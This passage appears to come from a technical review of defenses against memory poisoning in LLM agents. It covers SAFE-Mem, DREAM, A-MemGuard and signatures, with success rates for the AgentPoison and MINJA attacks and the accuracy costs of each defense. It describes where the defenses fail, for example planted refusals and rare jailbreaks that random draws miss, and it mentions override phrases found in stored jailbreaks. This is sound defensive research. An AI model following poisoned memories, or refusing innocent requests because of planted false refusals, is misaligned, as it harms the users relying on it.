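A second test used hospital records in a memory shared by several users, one of whom was hostile. With SAFE-Mem, the agent still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the targeted questions, slightly more often than with no defense. None of that code ran, because SAFE-Mem checks where the patient's ID came from before it allows a tool call. Without the scope label, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded.

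### Weakening suspicious entries

DREAM, the repair method in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, works on entries already stored. It multiplies each entry's similarity score by a weight w between 0 and 1. Between tasks, it repeats three steps.

1. Add a little random noise to every embedding.
2. Score each entry's stability by adding three terms: the similarity between the noisy and original versions, a term for how much closer the noisy version is to the original than to the average of the whole store, and an exponential function of the first term. An entry is suspicious if its total is well below the average total.
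3. Multiply the weight of a suspicious entry by e^(−λ), where λ = λ₀ (1 + k·s)(1 − c). Here s is the suspicion built up over earlier rounds, c is the entry's record of usefulness, and λ₀ and k are settings. The weight of a stable and useful entry moves back toward 1.

In tests using GPT-5.4-mini and hospital records, DREAM lowered AgentPoison's success rate from 100% to 2.1% and MINJA's from 90.7% to 1.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions in the AgentPoison test rose from 71% to 85%. DREAM answered ten requests about twice as fast as A-MemGuard and used 38% fewer tokens.

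The reason the method works is less clear. Liu and colleagues reason that planted memories are fragile and that noise exposes this. But the noise is the same in every direction, so how far it turns an embedding depends, on average, only on the embedding's length. The third term is therefore a function of the first, and only the comparison with the store's average responds to where an entry lies.

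The study's own breakdown is also puzzling, because AgentPoison's success rate was 3.7% with the first term alone and 2.1% with the second alone, but 77.0% with both. This suggests that the results depend on how the terms combine, so an operator should test the method again on each new store.

### What the measures cost without an attack

Most requests to most systems are harmless, so even a defense that rarely stops an attack has its full drawbacks every day. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured these drawbacks for simple versions of four defenses, using five long everyday conversations with no attacks. The agent, its memory and the judge stayed the same throughout.

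| Defense | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy (points) | Wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for injection phrases | 0% | +0.7 | None |
| Check on the source | 0% | +0.8 | None |
| Model screens each turn before storage | 1.5% | +4.7 | 0.4% of turns |
| Model screens each retrieved memory | 3.0% | +0.6 | 2.2% of memories |
| All four | 4.5% | +4.7 | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories |

No defense made the agent detectably less accurate, though the test could have missed a loss of one or two points. The gains of 4.7 points are probably not real benefits, because blocking one turn changes what the agent stores afterwards, and accuracy on a single conversation varied by up to 9 points even when a defense blocked nothing. The source check had nothing to block, because the conversations don't record where a turn came from and the system treated every turn as the user's by default.

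The accuracy figure understates the harm done by screening retrieved memories. Screening withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. A review of 50 withheld memories found that only two should have been withheld and 26 were relevant to the question, though losing them turned a correct answer into a wrong one only three times.

An earlier version of the study reported that this screening lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from running the defended agent on a different model from the undefended one. Other comparisons of defended and undefended agents could contain the same mistake.

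More elaborate defenses can reduce accuracy much more. On conversations from the same dataset, Li and colleagues found that A-MemGuard lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 38.1% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 50.4% to 19.7% with Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Which measures suit a store of attacks

A defensive library is supposed to contain harmful text, so a filter that rejects such text would remove examples the library needs. Bhowmik's phrase filter flagged nothing in everyday conversations, but stored jailbreaks often include the phrases it looks for, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. A model that screens entries for suspicious content would probably reject many of these jailbreaks too, and a perplexity filter would reject recorded attacks that end in gibberish.

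In a refusal-only library, the check for compliant answers mentioned earlier avoids this because it looks only at the responses. It would still miss a planted refusal of an innocent request.

Signatures fit example libraries best because they work regardless of what an entry contains. An operator of Safety Context Retrieval could sign each batch of examples after review and reject any unsigned entry. Signatures would protect MEMBRANE less, because it composes its own entries and a false lesson learned from poisoned feedback would get a valid signature. *MemLineage* (2026) combines signatures with a record of the entries each new one derives from, which would help an operator trace such a lesson and remove everything derived from it.

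SMSR's random draws suit attacks for which the library holds many similar examples. If only two of the 20 candidates match a rare attack, a draw of five misses both 55% of the time, leaving the model with no relevant example to follow.

A-MemGuard's vote could catch a single compliant answer among refusals. But a library that pairs attacks with harmless look-alikes deliberately contains entries that disagree, and the vote might discard the one entry that prevents a false refusal. The vote would also favor outdated policy. In the earlier login-page example, three old refusals would outvote the new, correct answer.

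There is little to check against the log of completed steps here, because a refusal example contains no claim that anything happened. For a guard like DeepResearchGuard, which stores its own verdicts, a log could confirm that the guard reached a verdict or that a person approved it, but not that the verdict was right.

SAFE-Mem separates describing from permitting, which seems more promising. An operator could let entries learned from user traffic describe an attack but let only staff grant permissions. Blocking would need similar limits, since false reasons to block did the most damage in MEMBRANE's poisoning test. Nobody has tried this on a guard. A guard that only returns a verdict may not be as well protected, because it lacks the final check on tool calls that stopped the attacks in the shared-memory test.

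DREAM could weaken good entries along with bad ones, because its rules also reduce the weight of an entry that is stable but has no record of usefulness, such as an example of a rare jailbreak. If such an entry has c = 0 and s = 0, then with λ₀ = 0.4, the best setting in the hospital test, its weight falls by a third each round and is below 2% of its starting value after ten rounds. The rules that delete unused records have the same drawback.
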